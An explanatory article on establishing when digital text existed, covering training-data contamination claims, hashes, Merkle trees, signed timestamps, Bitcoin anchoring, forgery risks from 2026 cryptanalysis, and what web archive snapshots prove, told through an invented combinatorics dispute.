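# Proving when information existed in a world flooded with synthetic text

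## What has to be proved, and why does synthetic text make it harder?

Dating a digital text means establishing when it came into existence, using evidence that the person who benefits from the date could not have faked. Lawyers and historians have long dealt with the same problem on paper. Dates matter for artificial intelligence because a language model, a program that learns to write from an enormous collection of existing text, can only have learned from what existed before its training ended. They therefore help determine whether a test of a model was fair, whether its knowledge stops where its developer says it does, and whether it worked out an answer or could have read it.

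Suppose that in March 2026 an AI company announces that its model has solved an open problem in combinatorics. The company says the model's training data ends in June 2025. In May 2026 a reader finds the same solution, including the same key lemma, on an obscure personal website. The page is dated 14 May 2021. If that date is right, the model may have repeated something it had read. If somebody copied the model's proof in April 2026 and backdated the page, the page played no part in the model's solution.

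The date on a web page proves very little by itself, because it is text like the rest of the page and whoever runs the website can change it in seconds. For this reason, Burden, Chiodo and colleagues warn in *Model Collapse and the Right to Uncontaminated Human-Generated Data* that date stamps cannot always distinguish pre-2022 material from later material.

### Five claims in one

A critic who posts the link with the comment "this was already online" may be making as many as five claims:

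1. The text existed by a certain date.
2. It was public.
3. A crawler, a program that follows links and saves the pages it finds, could have collected it.
4. It was in the training data.
5. The model learned it and used it.

Each of these can be true without the next. The author may have written the solution in 2021 and kept it on a laptop for five years before uploading it, in which case the text existed in 2021 but was not public. Or the page may have gone up in 2021, but with a script that builds it when a visitor opens it. People could read such a page while a crawler collected almost none of its text. *DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026), a study of machine-written websites, points out that Common Crawl, the nonprofit whose web archive goes into many training datasets, gets little text from such pages because it does not load them in a full browser.

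A crawled page may still be left out of the training data, because developers filter what crawlers collect. He and Govindan applied the quality rules of Dolma, an open training dataset, to a large sample of crawled pages, and about 15% of those with a reasonable amount of English text failed. The rules reject pages with few alphabetic words or too few common English ones, so they could easily reject a page that consists mostly of formulas. Finally, a model may be trained on a page only once, among billions of others, and retain nothing it can use. Or it may retain the old solution but still derive the result independently, just as mathematicians often rediscover known theorems.

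A page that the public can't open today may still have reached a model. Text scraped from a public site in 2018 remains available in datasets after the site has gone, the computer scientist Jesse Dodge told Scientific American, and some crawlers use paid accounts to get past paywalls. A model that can search the web may also retrieve a page that was never in its training data.

Dating evidence can disprove an accusation like this one, but it cannot prove it alone. If the critic's page is newer than the model's training data, the model cannot have learned the solution from it in training, and the rest of the accusation fails. If the page really is from 2021, that establishes only the first claim, and the critic still has to argue for the other four.

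### A newspaper and a postmark

The *latest possible date* of a text is the date by which it provably existed, though it may be older. The *earliest possible date* is the date before which it provably did not exist in its present form. Proving each takes different evidence, and people who argue about dates often offer one kind when they need the other.

A photograph of a hostage with the day's newspaper cannot be older than the newspaper, because nobody could have known the headlines in advance. It can be much newer, since anyone can keep an old newspaper. Starling Lab's *Time for Trusted Timestamping* (2024) uses this example to explain that proving data was created after a certain time is simple, because the author can include something current and unguessable, such as a headline or a stock price. Proving that data existed *before* a certain time is harder, because nothing the author puts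 into the file can prove it. Something outside the author's control has to have interacted with the file at the time.

A postmark shows that an envelope existed by a certain day, because the sender cannot get that day's stamp later. It doesn't date the letter inside, since someone can mail themselves an unsealed, empty envelope and put a letter in it years afterwards. A good postmark therefore has to be fixed to the contents.

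In the invented case, the critic needs a latest possible date for the page that falls before June 2025. So far the critic has only May 2026, when the reader found it. The company would like an earliest possible date after June 2025, but may struggle to get one because a proof in combinatorics doesn't mention current events. Unless the author made a slip, such as citing a paper from 2026, the argument could come from almost any year.

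### How to postmark a file

A *hash* ties the mark to the contents. It is a short, fixed-length fingerprint that a public mathematical recipe computes from the whole file. SHA-256, a widely used recipe, turns any file, from a sentence to a film, into 256 bits, usually written as 64 letters and digits. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single comma gives a completely different one. In practice nobody can find a second file with the same hash. A witness who noted down those 64 characters in 2021 could therefore confirm in 2026 that a file is the same one, without having kept or even seen the original.

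A hash matches only an exact copy of the original file. If the author saves the page again with different line breaks, the old hash no longer matches, though no reader would notice the change. An author who wants to rely on a hash therefore has to keep the original file unchanged. A hash also can't be used to show that two differently worded texts make the same argument.

A *digital signature* links a file to a person, or more exactly to a key. The signer keeps one key secret and publishes a matching one. The signer uses the secret key and the file's hash to compute a value that anyone can check with the public key, but that nobody could produce without the secret one. This establishes who vouched for the file but not when, since the signer can write any date into the file before signing. Starling Lab explains that once a secret key leaks, strangers can make valid-looking signatures with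 it, so an old signature keeps its value only if independent evidence places it before the leak. Apple requires such evidence when developers sign software.

A *timestamp* is evidence from outside the author's control that a given hash existed by a given time. A service that issues timestamps to thousands of people can avoid publishing thousands of hashes by using a *Merkle tree*, a tree of hashes that reduces them to one. Suppose there are four documents, A, B, C and D. H stands for the hash function, and the plus sign means writing one value after another.

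```
                root = H(ab + cd)
               /                 \
        ab = H(a + b)       cd = H(c + d)
         /       \           /       \
     a = H(A)  b = H(B)  c = H(C)  d = H(D)
```

The service hashes each document, then hashes the results in pairs, and publishes only the root. Publishing it in a record that is hard to rewrite, such as a newspaper or a blockchain (a public ledger that many computers keep jointly), is called *anchoring*. Suppose the solution is document C. To show later that C was in the tree, its author needs the file and two values, d and ab. Anyone can then hash C to get c, combine c with d to get cd, combine ab with cd, and compare the result with the published root. If C has changed by one character, the comparison fails. The author never needs to see A, B or D. Each doubling of the number of documents adds one value to the proof, so a tree of a million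 documents requires about twenty. Several of the systems in Starling Lab's *Timestamp Verification* work this way and publish their roots on public ledgers.

### Synthetic backfill

*Synthetic backfill* is machine-written text that someone presents as older than it is, or that readers are liable to mistake for older text. Forging the past is an old practice. Shapiro and Mattmann (2024), in *AI is Coming for the Past, too*, recall the Zinoviev letter, a supposed message from the head of the Communist International that the *Daily Mail* printed four days before the British election of 1924, and the discredited documents about George W. Bush's military service behind a story that CBS News withdrew in 2004. They argue that people have used all the techniques before, but near-perfect fakes used to take skill and time.

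Synthetic text makes it easier to fake a page's surroundings as well as the page itself. Those surroundings used to be some evidence that a page was genuine, because few forgers would write five years of ordinary blog posts around one important one. He and Govindan note that current AI website builders can produce a whole blog from its title and one sentence about each post. In an afternoon, the person who backdated the combinatorics page could add a follow-up post, a few comments dated 2022 and a second blog that links to the first.

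Most misleading dates probably don't come from someone deliberately backdating a page to deceive. The owner of a genuine 2021 page about the problem might add the new solution in 2026, with a chatbot's help, while the publishing software still displays the original date. That page is synthetic backfill even though nobody lied. The metadata, the descriptive fields that software attaches to a page, may also be wrong. When He and Govindan used an automatic tool to extract dates from archived pages, they had to discard 2.5% as clearly false, because the date either fell after the day Common Crawl saved the page or came from a copyright notice. The first check catches only dates that are too late, so it would miss a 2026 page dated 2021.

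A website's age is not a safe guide either. Of 2,470 mostly machine-written sites that He and Govindan found through Bing searches in 2025, about two-thirds had a page in the Internet Archive from before 2023. Some were abandoned addresses that new operators had taken over. CGS.org, for example, once belonged to the nonprofit Center for Governmental Studies and later hosted generic posts on subjects from weather to tattoos. More were sites that had kept running but switched to machine-written text.

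A correct page date can also mislead, because a new page may contain old text. *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024) needed passages that were not in a certain training corpus. It used documents published after the corpus cutoff, from sources with clear publication dates, but treated this as only a partial safeguard. It then checked each passage against the corpus, using stored hashes of 50-character strings.

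### How much of the web is machine-written

Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025) reports that Europol, the European Union's police agency, estimated in 2022 that AI would generate 90% of online content by 2026. Measured shares are far lower, but they vary considerably, partly because some cover the whole web and others only new content.

Two studies cover old and new pages together. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) sampled 5.1 million pages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots between 2019 and 2026. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center study, drew 490,000 English pages from the same archive and looked separately at those with a publication date after ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022.

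*The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) identified new material using the oldest copy in the Internet Archive rather than the dates on the pages. That copy shows only that a site existed by then, so a site counted as new may be somewhat older. The marketing agency Graphite relied on publication dates for its sample of 55,400 articles, described in Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026). He and Govindan judged whole websites from 15 pages each and dated each site by the earliest archive date among those pages.

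| Source | What the share refers to | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | All pages, August 2026, with machine-written or machine-edited text | about 24% |
| Visokay and colleagues | English-only pages, same month | 32.8% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages, July 2026, with signs of AI writing or editing | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | Those among them with a date after ChatGPT's release | 35% |
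| Dolezal and colleagues | New English-language sites by mid-2025, AI-written or AI-assisted | about 35% |
| Graphite, in Axios | New English articles, early 2025 to March 2026, mainly AI-written | about 50% |
| He and Govindan | English sites new to the archive in January to July 2026, mostly AI-written | 20.9% |

All of these figures come from detectors, programs that estimate from a text's style whether a machine wrote it. Detectors flag some human pages and miss some machine pages. If *p* is the true share of machine pages, *s* the fraction of machine pages the detector catches and *e* the fraction of human pages it wrongly flags, the flagged share is *f* = *ps* + (1 − *p*)*e*, which gives *p* = (*f* − *e*)/(*s* − *e*). A detector that catches 72% of machine pages and wrongly flags 4.5% of human pages would flag 20% of all pages when the true share is about 23%.

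Visokay and colleagues applied a more elaborate version of this correction separately to different kinds of page. To find *e*, they ran their detectors on crawls from before 2022 and counted every flag as a mistake. Their main detector wrongly flagged 4.5% of English-only pages and 28.5% of pages that mixed English with another language, although they had set it to wrongly flag only 1% of human text. Outside English, it caught only 36% of the machine text in their benchmark. The 24% estimate therefore depends heavily on modelling, and its narrow statistical range (22.9 to 24.4%) probably understates its uncertainty.

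The gap between 32.8% and 10% for English pages is harder to explain, since both teams used the same open detector. Bestvater and colleagues reported the flagged share without correction. The formula raises their 10% to only about 13%, using the 1% of pages flagged before ChatGPT and the same 72% catch rate. The rest of the gap must come from choices such as which pages to count, how much menu and footer text to include, and where to set the threshold. For the English-language web, it is probably better to use the range than a single number.

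The figure for dated pages relies on the publication dates in the pages' code. Only 10 to 15% of the pages had such a date, as Pew Research Center explains in its methodology, and the filter took those dates at face value. A machine-written page falsely dated 2021 would therefore drop out of the count.

He and Govindan's method wrongly flags only 0.12% of human sites, but it is becoming less reliable on new models. When they built 67 sites in September 2026 with a tool from the website company Wix, the method detected none of them. It also missed every site they made with several of the year's newer models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. A commercial detector did identify the new Wix sites, but it cost over 300 times as much. They therefore call their 20.9% figure a lower bound. A clean result from a cheap detector would be very weak evidence that a person wrote the disputed combinatorics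 page.

### Low-background steel

Steel made after the first nuclear explosion in 1945 was very slightly radioactive, because steelmakers blow air, or oxygen taken from it, into molten iron, and the air now contained traces of radioactive material. Builders of sensitive radiation detectors turned to older steel, some of it from sunken warships, which became known as low-background steel. Soon after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, people began comparing earlier text to this steel. Burden and colleagues use the comparison to argue that companies that gathered their data before then own something newcomers can no longer collect.

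The older text seems nearly free of chatbot writing. Visokay and colleagues ran a commercial detector, Pangram 4, on 20,100 pages from crawls before 2022, and it flagged two. But Dolezal and colleagues found that an earlier version of Pangram failed to detect text from two older OpenAI models, davinci-002 and babbage-002, so a little output from systems before ChatGPT could have gone unnoticed.

The comparison doesn't help with dating text, though, because text has no measurable property like the radioactivity of steel. A well-made imitation of a 2021 blog post may be identical, letter for letter, to something a person could have written in 2021, so its date has to come from a record outside the text. The trends also differ. Radioactivity in the air fell after the partial test ban of 1963, and ordinary new steel is now good enough for most purposes, while Visokay and colleagues estimate that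 the machine-written share of the web has been growing by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025.

Shapiro and Mattmann propose that AI companies, which have already indexed much of the world's digitized past, record hashes of it now so that later forgeries stand out. A hash recorded in 2024 proves only that the text existed by then. It would help against a forged newspaper page that appears in 2030, but it cannot distinguish a genuine 1924 letter from one forged in 2023. If someone outside the author's control had recorded a hash of the combinatorics page in 2021, the record would show that the solution existed four years before the model's training data ended, and that almost certainly no chatbot wrote it.

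## How does a cryptographic timestamp prove a date?

A hash recorded in 2021 would show that the combinatorics solution existed then, but only if readers in 2026 believe the record. The author could have posted the 64-character hash on a blog or a social network. *Easy Cryptographic Timestamping of Files*, a practical guide with scripts, points out that the author would then have to prove the date of the post as well. Cryptographers have developed three main designs for an independent witness, which differ mostly in who would have to cheat for a false date to be accepted.

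### Linked receipts

In *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (1991), Stuart Haber and W. Scott Stornetta describe two problems with a service that keeps a copy of every document and records when it arrived. Clients have to reveal their documents to the service, and the service could collude with a client to backdate a document. Sending only a hash of the document solves the first problem. To solve the second, Haber and Stornetta made each receipt depend on the one before it.

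Suppose the hash of the solution is the 5,000th request that the service receives. The signed receipt contains the request's number, its time, the client's name, the hash and a link to request 4,999. If *y*ₙ is the hash in request *n*, *t*ₙ its time, IDₙ the client and *L*ₙ the link, then

```
L(n)        = ( t(n-1), ID(n-1), y(n-1), H(L(n-1)) )
receipt(n)  = ( n, t(n), ID(n), y(n), L(n) )
```

Each link contains a hash of the previous link, which contains a hash of the one before that, so every receipt fixes the whole history up to that point. When request 5,001 arrives, the service also tells client 5,000 who sent it.

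Suppose that in 2026 the service wants to add a receipt dated 2021. Client 5,001 already holds a signed receipt containing the hash from request 5,000, so the service can't insert another request between those two. A suspicious reader can ask the neighbouring clients for their receipts, and then ask their neighbours. The service could deceive the reader only by inventing a chain of fake clients so long that the reader gives up checking.

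This check relies on strangers keeping their receipts for years. In a later paper with Dave Bayer, Haber and Stornetta proposed combining many requests in a Merkle tree and publishing the root somewhere prominent. In 1995, Surety, the company that grew out of their work, began printing a weekly hash in the classified advertisements of the *New York Times*. To backdate a document to an earlier week, a forger would have to change that week's hash in every library copy of the newspaper, so nobody has to trust Surety about the date. The date is precise only to the week, but that is enough for the combinatorics dispute, which is about years.

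### A signed token

RFC 3161, an internet standard from 2001, does without the chain and relies on one trusted organisation, a *time-stamping authority*. It works like this:

1. The client hashes the file and sends the authority the hash, the name of the hash function and usually a *nonce*, a random number that ties the answer to this request.
2. The authority reads its clock and puts the time, the hash, the nonce and a serial number into a token.
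3. The authority signs the token, with a key that it uses for nothing else, and sends it back.
4. Years later, a reader hashes the file again, compares the result with the token and checks the signature. The reader also checks the chain of certificates, signed statements about who owns which key, that leads from the authority to an organisation the reader's software already trusts.

The client gets the token immediately, and its time can be accurate to the second or better. But a dishonest authority could set its clock to 14 May 2021 and sign a token that would look valid. The reader has to trust the authority to be honest, keep accurate time and keep its signing key secret.

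The reader also needs someone else to have kept the authority's old certificates and revocation notices. In *Bitcoin-Anchored Temporal Proof for Transparency Services*, a draft specification, Fassbender (2026), who also operates anchoring services, writes that tokens an authority has already issued stay valid if it closes in an orderly way, but not if it revokes its certificate because someone stole the key. Without those records, a reader can't tell which happened. RFC 3161 suggests getting tokens from two authorities, so that a forger would need both keys.

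### OpenTimestamps with four documents

OpenTimestamps, a free protocol in use since 2016, replaces the newspaper with Bitcoin. About every ten minutes, the Bitcoin network adds a block of transactions to its public ledger. Each block starts with an 80-byte header, which holds a Merkle root of the block's transactions, a time and the hash of the previous header. The headers therefore form a chain much like Haber and Stornetta's. The original Bitcoin paper cites their work in three of its eight references. To add a block, computers called miners try enormous numbers of possible headers until one has a hash below a set limit. This *proof of work* makes earlier blocks very expensive to change.

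Suppose that four strangers stamp documents A, B, C and D in the same second, and that C is the combinatorics solution.

1. The author's software hashes C, adds a random number to the hash and hashes the result. It sends only this last value, c′, to a *calendar server*, a computer that collects hashes from the public. The random number prevents the server from recognising a file whose hash it already knows.
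2. The calendar server combines a′, b′, c′ and d′ into a Merkle tree. It returns the two values that the author needs to get from c′ to the root, and promises to put the root on the blockchain. Until it does, the proof is *pending*.
3. Some hours later, the server sends a Bitcoin transaction that carries the root in a field for data. In practice it first combines the roots from many seconds in another tree, so that one transaction covers them all.
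4. A miner includes the transaction in a block.
5. The author's software fetches the missing steps from the server and saves them in a small proof file next to C.

The finished proof is a list of operations. The notation is that of the earlier tree, with HH for hashing twice, as Bitcoin does.

```
c    = H(C)
c'   = H(c + random number)
cd'  = H(c' + d')
root = H(ab' + cd')
t    = HH(start of transaction + root + end of transaction)
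m    = HH(t combined with its neighbours, level by level)

compare m with the Merkle root in the block's header
```

In a block of 2,000 transactions, the last step takes eleven rounds. If the results match, C existed before the miner finished that block.

A reader needs only the file, the proof and the block header to check the timestamp, even if the calendar server closed years ago. A dishonest server could lose or ignore a request, but it could not add a hash to an existing block. The older service OriginStamp also put one hash a day on the Bitcoin blockchain, according to *Easy Cryptographic Timestamping of Files*, but readers had to look up that day's full list of hashes in its archives. OriginStamp no longer runs, so a user who did not save the list needs a copy from somebody who did.

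The service is almost free because millions of authors can share one transaction. In 2017, a single transaction covered hundreds of millions of files from the Internet Archive.

To backdate a solution from May 2026 to May 2021, a forger would have to redo the 2021 block and the roughly 260,000 blocks after it, faster than all the other miners extend the real chain. Miners sometimes replace very recent blocks, so Fassbender advises treating a proof as final only once at least five blocks follow the one that contains it.

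The reader still needs the right headers, and looking one up on a website means trusting that website. Under Fassbender's rules, a program that relies on such a site must return "unverifiable", but according to the draft, Fassbender's own published checking program still relies on one. A careful reader would run Bitcoin software that checks the chain itself. The complete set of headers takes up only about 80 megabytes, so libraries could easily keep copies, as they do with newspapers.

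### How precise is a block's time?

The order of the blocks is exact, but the miner chooses the time in each header, within two limits. The time must be later than the median of the times in the previous eleven blocks, and no more than about two hours ahead of the clocks of the computers that check the block. At ten minutes a block, the median is normally about an hour old, so the stated time is usually between an hour before the true time and two hours after it. A block's stated time can even be earlier than that of the block it follows, by about two hours in Fassbender's example of block 156114.

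A timestamp proves the latest date by which a file must have existed, so an inaccurate block time is a problem only if it is too early, which makes the file look older than it is. Several dishonest miners in a row could increase this error, though it is unlikely to exceed a day. A calendar server may wait hours before sending its transaction, but this is harmless because it only makes the proven date later than it could have been.

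None of this matters for telling 2021 from 2026, but it would if two laboratories announced the same result on the same afternoon. Signed tokens would serve them better, and they could also anchor the same files in Bitcoin.

### Proving that a file is not older

The author can establish a file's earliest possible date by including a number nobody could have predicted, which serves the same purpose as the newspaper in the hostage photograph. A *randomness beacon* is a public service that releases such numbers on a fixed schedule. The one run by NIST, the US standards institute, publishes 512 random bits every minute. If a file contains one of these numbers, its present version was made after NIST released the number.

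The reader has to believe that nobody knew the number beforehand, but NIST itself could have known it. The beacon drand reduces that risk by dividing the work among many organisations, so that a set number of them would have to collude to learn a number early. The hash of a Bitcoin block also works because nobody can choose it in advance, although a miner who dislikes a hash can discard the block and lose the reward.

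Combining the two methods gives a date range. An author who copies the latest block hash into a file at noon and has the file timestamped by evening can show that the file took its final form that afternoon.

However, a block hash dates only the file, not the ideas in it. Anyone can paste a proof from 2021 under this morning's hash. The hash is stronger evidence when the content depends on it. Suppose the AI company had used the hash of a block from 1 March 2026 to set the random choices its model makes while writing. If an independent expert could then rerun the model and get the same transcript, that transcript could not have existed before 1 March, although the model might still have learned the solution in training.

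A beacon can't help the company with the page dated 2021 either, because someone who wants a page to look old has no reason to put a fresh number in it.

### How could someone forge an old timestamp?

The easiest target for a forger is a signing key. Anyone who has an authority's secret key, whether they stole it, worked it out from the public key or run the authority, can produce a flawless token for any past date on which that key was in use. Genuine tokens signed with the same key also become doubtful, because a reader can't tell them from forgeries.

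| What goes wrong | Linked receipts with a printed hash | Signed token | Bitcoin anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| The operator wants to backdate a file | The printed hash won't match | The false token looks genuine | The operator can't add to an old block |
| Someone gets the operator's signing key | The printed hash still holds | The thief can choose any date | The proof doesn't depend on a key |
| The service closes | Clients need their path to the printed hash | Readers need the old certificates | Finished proofs still work, pending ones don't |
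| Someone can match a new file to an old hash | The proof fails | The proof fails | The proof fails |

All three designs share the last weakness because they stamp a hash, not the file. But a hash function can first fail in a milder way, by allowing collisions. A *collision* is a pair of different files that one person constructs to have the same hash. A *second preimage* is a new file that matches the hash of an existing file, and it is far harder to find.

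In 2007 the cryptographers Marc Stevens, Arjen Lenstra and Benne de Weger made twelve files with the same hash under MD5, an old and broken hash function. Each file named a different winner of the 2008 US presidential election. They published the hash and announced that they had predicted the winner. After the election, they could have revealed the file naming the actual winner and claimed it was their only prediction.

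All twelve files had to exist before they published the hash, though. A forger who first saw the combinatorics proof in 2026 could not use a collision to attach it to an ordinary hash from 2021. In 2006, John Kelsey and Tadayoshi Kohno described a trick that takes more computation, in which someone publishes a specially prepared hash and later fits a new text to it. The forger must still plan this deception before publishing the hash.

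This affects how to read old evidence that uses SHA-1, the predecessor of SHA-256. *Easy Cryptographic Timestamping of Files* warns that collisions have been affordable since 2017, so a timestamp on a SHA-1 hash proves less than it used to. Many researchers keep their drafts in Git, a program that records every saved version of a project and has traditionally identified versions by SHA-1 hashes. Git's own dates are not evidence, because authors can set them to anything. But if the author of the solution had an outside timestamp from 2021 on a Git version, it would still be good evidence, unless the author was already preparing a fraud in 2021. Timestamping the SHA-256 hash of each file removes that doubt and lets the author show one file later without handing over the whole project.

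### What do the attacks of 2026 threaten?

Many authorities sign with RSA, which is secure only as long as it is hard to split a large number into its two prime factors. Anyone who factors the number in an authority's public key can compute the secret key and issue backdated tokens.

In September 2026 two numbers from the RSA challenge, a public list of test cases, fell within 16 days. *New RSA number factored* reports that Eric Lu announced the factors of RSA-260, which has 862 bits. Scientific American found that Lu had given very few details of the method. Weis (2026), in *RSA-896*, then published the factors of an 896-bit number, found with Anthropic's model Claude. Claude adapted existing factoring software to run on graphics processors, or GPUs, and the computation took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, according to Eisele (2026), in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*

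Neither record endangers keys of the size in common use. Ivezic (2026), in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, concludes that 2,048-bit keys remain out of reach of ordinary, non-quantum computers. The best general factoring method takes time roughly proportional to

exp(1.923 · (ln *N*)^(1/3) · (ln ln *N*)^(2/3)),

where *N* is the number to factor. From this scaling, the monitoring website *Is RSA broken?* estimates that a 2,048-bit key is 3.5 × 10¹⁰ times harder than RSA-896. At the efficiency of the September run, that would take about a trillion GPU-years.

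For 1,024-bit keys, the same formula gives a factor of only about 30, or some 900 GPU-years, which a large company could afford. *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that in November the agents further reduced the cost of forging 1,024-bit signatures. A researcher has already factored the keys of a certificate authority from the 1990s, according to a software company's news digest (Cosmic, 2026). A token from 2003 with a 1,024-bit signature is therefore weak evidence by itself. A token from 2021 probably has a longer key, because the industry's rules for timestamping signed software have required RSA keys of at least 3,072 bits since June of that year.

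The news about elliptic curves, the main alternative to RSA, is more worrying and less clear. Nobody has published an attack, but Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that in December 2026 three US agencies said AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affect some cryptography now in use. The agencies said the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat". The National Security Agency (NSA) also published a list of algorithms that operators of sensitive government systems should look for.

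In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (2026), the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda reads the list as a sign that 256-bit curves, including the widely used P-256, are probably broken or much weaker than experts had thought. He names RSA and the larger curve P-384 as possible stopgaps. In *Why the NSA wants you to hurry* (2026), Hurst is less convinced, because the NSA's earlier guidance already specified P-384 and long RSA keys. But in *What do we do with keys?* (2026), Garrett notes that the makers of Chrome and Firefox have both announced moves away from P-256, with Chrome giving certificate authorities only days to adjust. Browser makers seldom move that fast without a reason, so it seems prudent to treat a token signed with P-256 as evidence that may soon become unreliable.

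The attack on HAWK threatens no existing timestamps because nobody had deployed HAWK, a candidate for a US standard for signatures that should withstand quantum computers. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found the attack, working largely on its own with occasional human guidance. For the smaller of HAWK's two main key sizes, the attack reduced the estimated number of operations needed to find a secret key from 2¹⁵⁰ to at most 2¹⁰⁸. Doubling the key size would have restored the security margin but removed much of what made HAWK attractive, and its designers withdrew it the day after Anthropic's report.

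HAWK shows that replacement signatures can fail too. Authorities that leave RSA and elliptic curves will probably move to ML-DSA, the quantum-resistant signature the NSA recommends. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, quotes a statement in which Anthropic called ML-DSA one of the strongest methods available. Anthropic also said in it that new theoretical results had lowered its long-term confidence in the kind of mathematical problem ML-DSA relies on.

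### Why do hash-based anchors fail differently?

None of these attacks breaks SHA-256. Factoring and elliptic-curve attacks exploit the mathematical relation between a public key and its secret key, and a hash function has no secret key to find.

Bitcoin uses signatures, on a 256-bit curve called secp256k1, to control who can spend coins. Garrett suspects that this curve is weak too if the problem extends beyond P-256. Such a weakness could be disastrous for bitcoin owners, but it would not let anyone move a hash into an old block. Readers who check an OpenTimestamps proof hash the transaction and never check its signature, so a thief who broke the curve could empty the calendar server's wallet without affecting any finished proof.

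If thefts destroyed Bitcoin's value, most miners would leave, and new blocks would become easy to rewrite. Rewriting the blocks of 2021 would still mean repeating the work done since then, and the result wouldn't match any saved copy of the original headers.

A broken signature method casts doubt on every old token that relies on it, while an ordinary collision attack on SHA-256 would mostly affect files stamped afterwards. A practical second-preimage attack would be much worse because it would undermine anchors of every age. No attack close to that is publicly known.

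### Renewing a proof before it weakens

The holder of an ageing timestamp can renew it by timestamping it again. Suppose someone has a token from May 2021, signed with P-256. They hash the token and either have an authority with a stronger signature stamp the hash or anchor it in Bitcoin. The new timestamp shows that the old token existed on the day of renewal. If nobody could forge P-256 signatures by then, the old token must be genuine, and its 2021 date remains valid even after P-256 is broken.

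RFC 4998, an internet standard from 2007, defines *evidence records*, files that hold such a series of timestamps along with the certificates needed to check them. It distinguishes two kinds of renewal:

- **When a signature method or key is weakening**, the holder stamps the latest timestamp again. This doesn't require the original documents, so an archive can do it quickly.
- **When the hash function is weakening**, the holder has to hash the documents again with a stronger function, combine the results with the earlier records, and stamp that. Otherwise a forger might later swap in a different document with the same old hash.

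The second kind is slow for an archive with millions of files because its computers have to read every file. A Merkle tree at least reduces the number of new timestamps to one.

A token has to be renewed before anyone can carry out the attack, and it may be hard to know when that becomes possible. According to Mowshowitz, the warnings of December 2026 followed unpublished findings at OpenAI and Anthropic. A P-256 token renewed that month would be safe only from people who learned the attack later. In the combinatorics dispute, that could matter if the company accused of copying were also one of the few that could forge the evidence. A renewal from 2024 would be much more convincing.

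### Courts and public logs

Under the European Union's eIDAS regulation of 2014, supervised providers can issue *qualified* electronic time stamps. Under Article 41(2), courts must presume that the date and time on these stamps are accurate and that nobody has altered the stamped data, so a party who disputes the date has to disprove it. Courts may not reject other electronic timestamps just because they are electronic or unqualified, but they don't carry this presumption.

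As Fassbender acknowledges, a Bitcoin anchor carries no such presumption. An author who expects a lawsuit in Europe may therefore want both a qualified token for the judge and an anchor in case someone later questions the timestamping authority or its key.

Engineers are also trying to make signed records harder to manipulate by putting them in public logs. SCITT, a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force, a standards body, describes an architecture for this in RFC 9943. A producer signs a statement about a file, such as a program or an AI model's weights. A *transparency service* adds the statement to a log designed so that auditors can detect deleted or altered entries, and returns a receipt that proves the statement is in the log.

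The service still supplies the time of each entry. Fassbender gives the example of an AI laboratory that registers its model weights and safety evaluations. A regulator who suspects someone backdated an entry must rely on the log operator's claim about when it arrived. The draft would have the service anchor individual statements, or the Merkle root of the whole log, in Bitcoin. The operator could then no longer pretend that a log made in 2026 had existed in 2021.

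This is an individual proposal, not an adopted standard, and the current version expires in March 2027. The draft also describes a gap. A bare root is 32 bytes and doesn't identify the log it came from, so a dishonest operator could anchor the roots of two conflicting logs and later show whichever one was more convenient. To guard against this, the service would have to anchor a fuller record with its name, the size of the log and a reference to the previous record. Even then, nobody could tell from the anchor whether the operator had left something out.

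### What would a timestamp settle in the combinatorics case?

If the website's owner produced the page's original file, with an OpenTimestamps proof linking it to a block from 14 May 2021, the company could no longer suggest that the owner had copied its model's proof in 2026.

That would settle only the first of the critic's five claims. It wouldn't show that the page was public, since publishing a hash doesn't publish the text. The timestamp also doesn't identify the author, because anyone who has a file can stamp it. Somebody else may have found the solution in 2015, and the first person to stamp a text is not necessarily the first to write it. The argument in the file could also be wrong, because miners and calendar servers never receive it. A person could also stamp a thousand different guesses and later reveal only the right one, though that is less plausible for a complete proof than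 for a one-line prediction.

If the owner has no timestamp, the reader can conclude almost nothing from that, because very few people stamp their web pages. Nobody can create the missing timestamp afterwards. A reader who finds the page in May 2026 can still save and stamp it that day, which would expose any later changes to the text. To show that the page existed before then, the reader has to look for a copy that somebody else happened to save.

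## What does an archived web page prove?

A web archive visits pages and keeps dated copies of them, called *snapshots*. The largest, the Wayback Machine, belongs to the Internet Archive, a nonprofit library that began saving the web in 1996. It has saved more than one trillion pages, according to Elbsides' *'We Have Always Been at War With Eastasia'* (2026), a conference talk on attacks against web archives.

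Suppose a reader looks up the combinatorics page there and finds a snapshot from 3 September 2022. If the snapshot is genuine, it helps the critic more than a private timestamp would, because it shows that the solution was public almost three years before the model's training data ended and that at least one crawler could collect it.

A snapshot also doesn't depend on the page's owner. The Internet Archive's *Digital archives* (2024) describes an article that the *New York Times* changed without telling readers. The page kept its original date, and people discovered the change only because the Wayback Machine held earlier versions.

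### How an archive saves and replays a page

A capture begins when a crawler follows a link or somebody asks the archive to save a page. The archive requests the page and stores the reply in a WARC (Web ARChive) file, a standard format. A WARC record contains the web address, the time by the archive's clock, the exact bytes the server sent, and usually a hash of those bytes.

The capture time also appears as 14 digits in the snapshot's address. For example, 20220903101500 means 10:15 on 3 September 2022, in universal time. If the archive is honest, the saved text existed by then. The capture doesn't confirm the "14 May 2021" date shown on the page.

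Most web pages consist of a main HTML file, which usually holds the text, and the separate images, style sheets and scripts it refers to. The archive collects these files separately, sometimes months apart, and misses some. When a reader opens the snapshot, the archive's software redirects each reference to a stored copy, generally the one closest in time to the main file. A snapshot from 2022 can therefore display a photograph from 2019 and run a script from 2026 under a banner with a single date.

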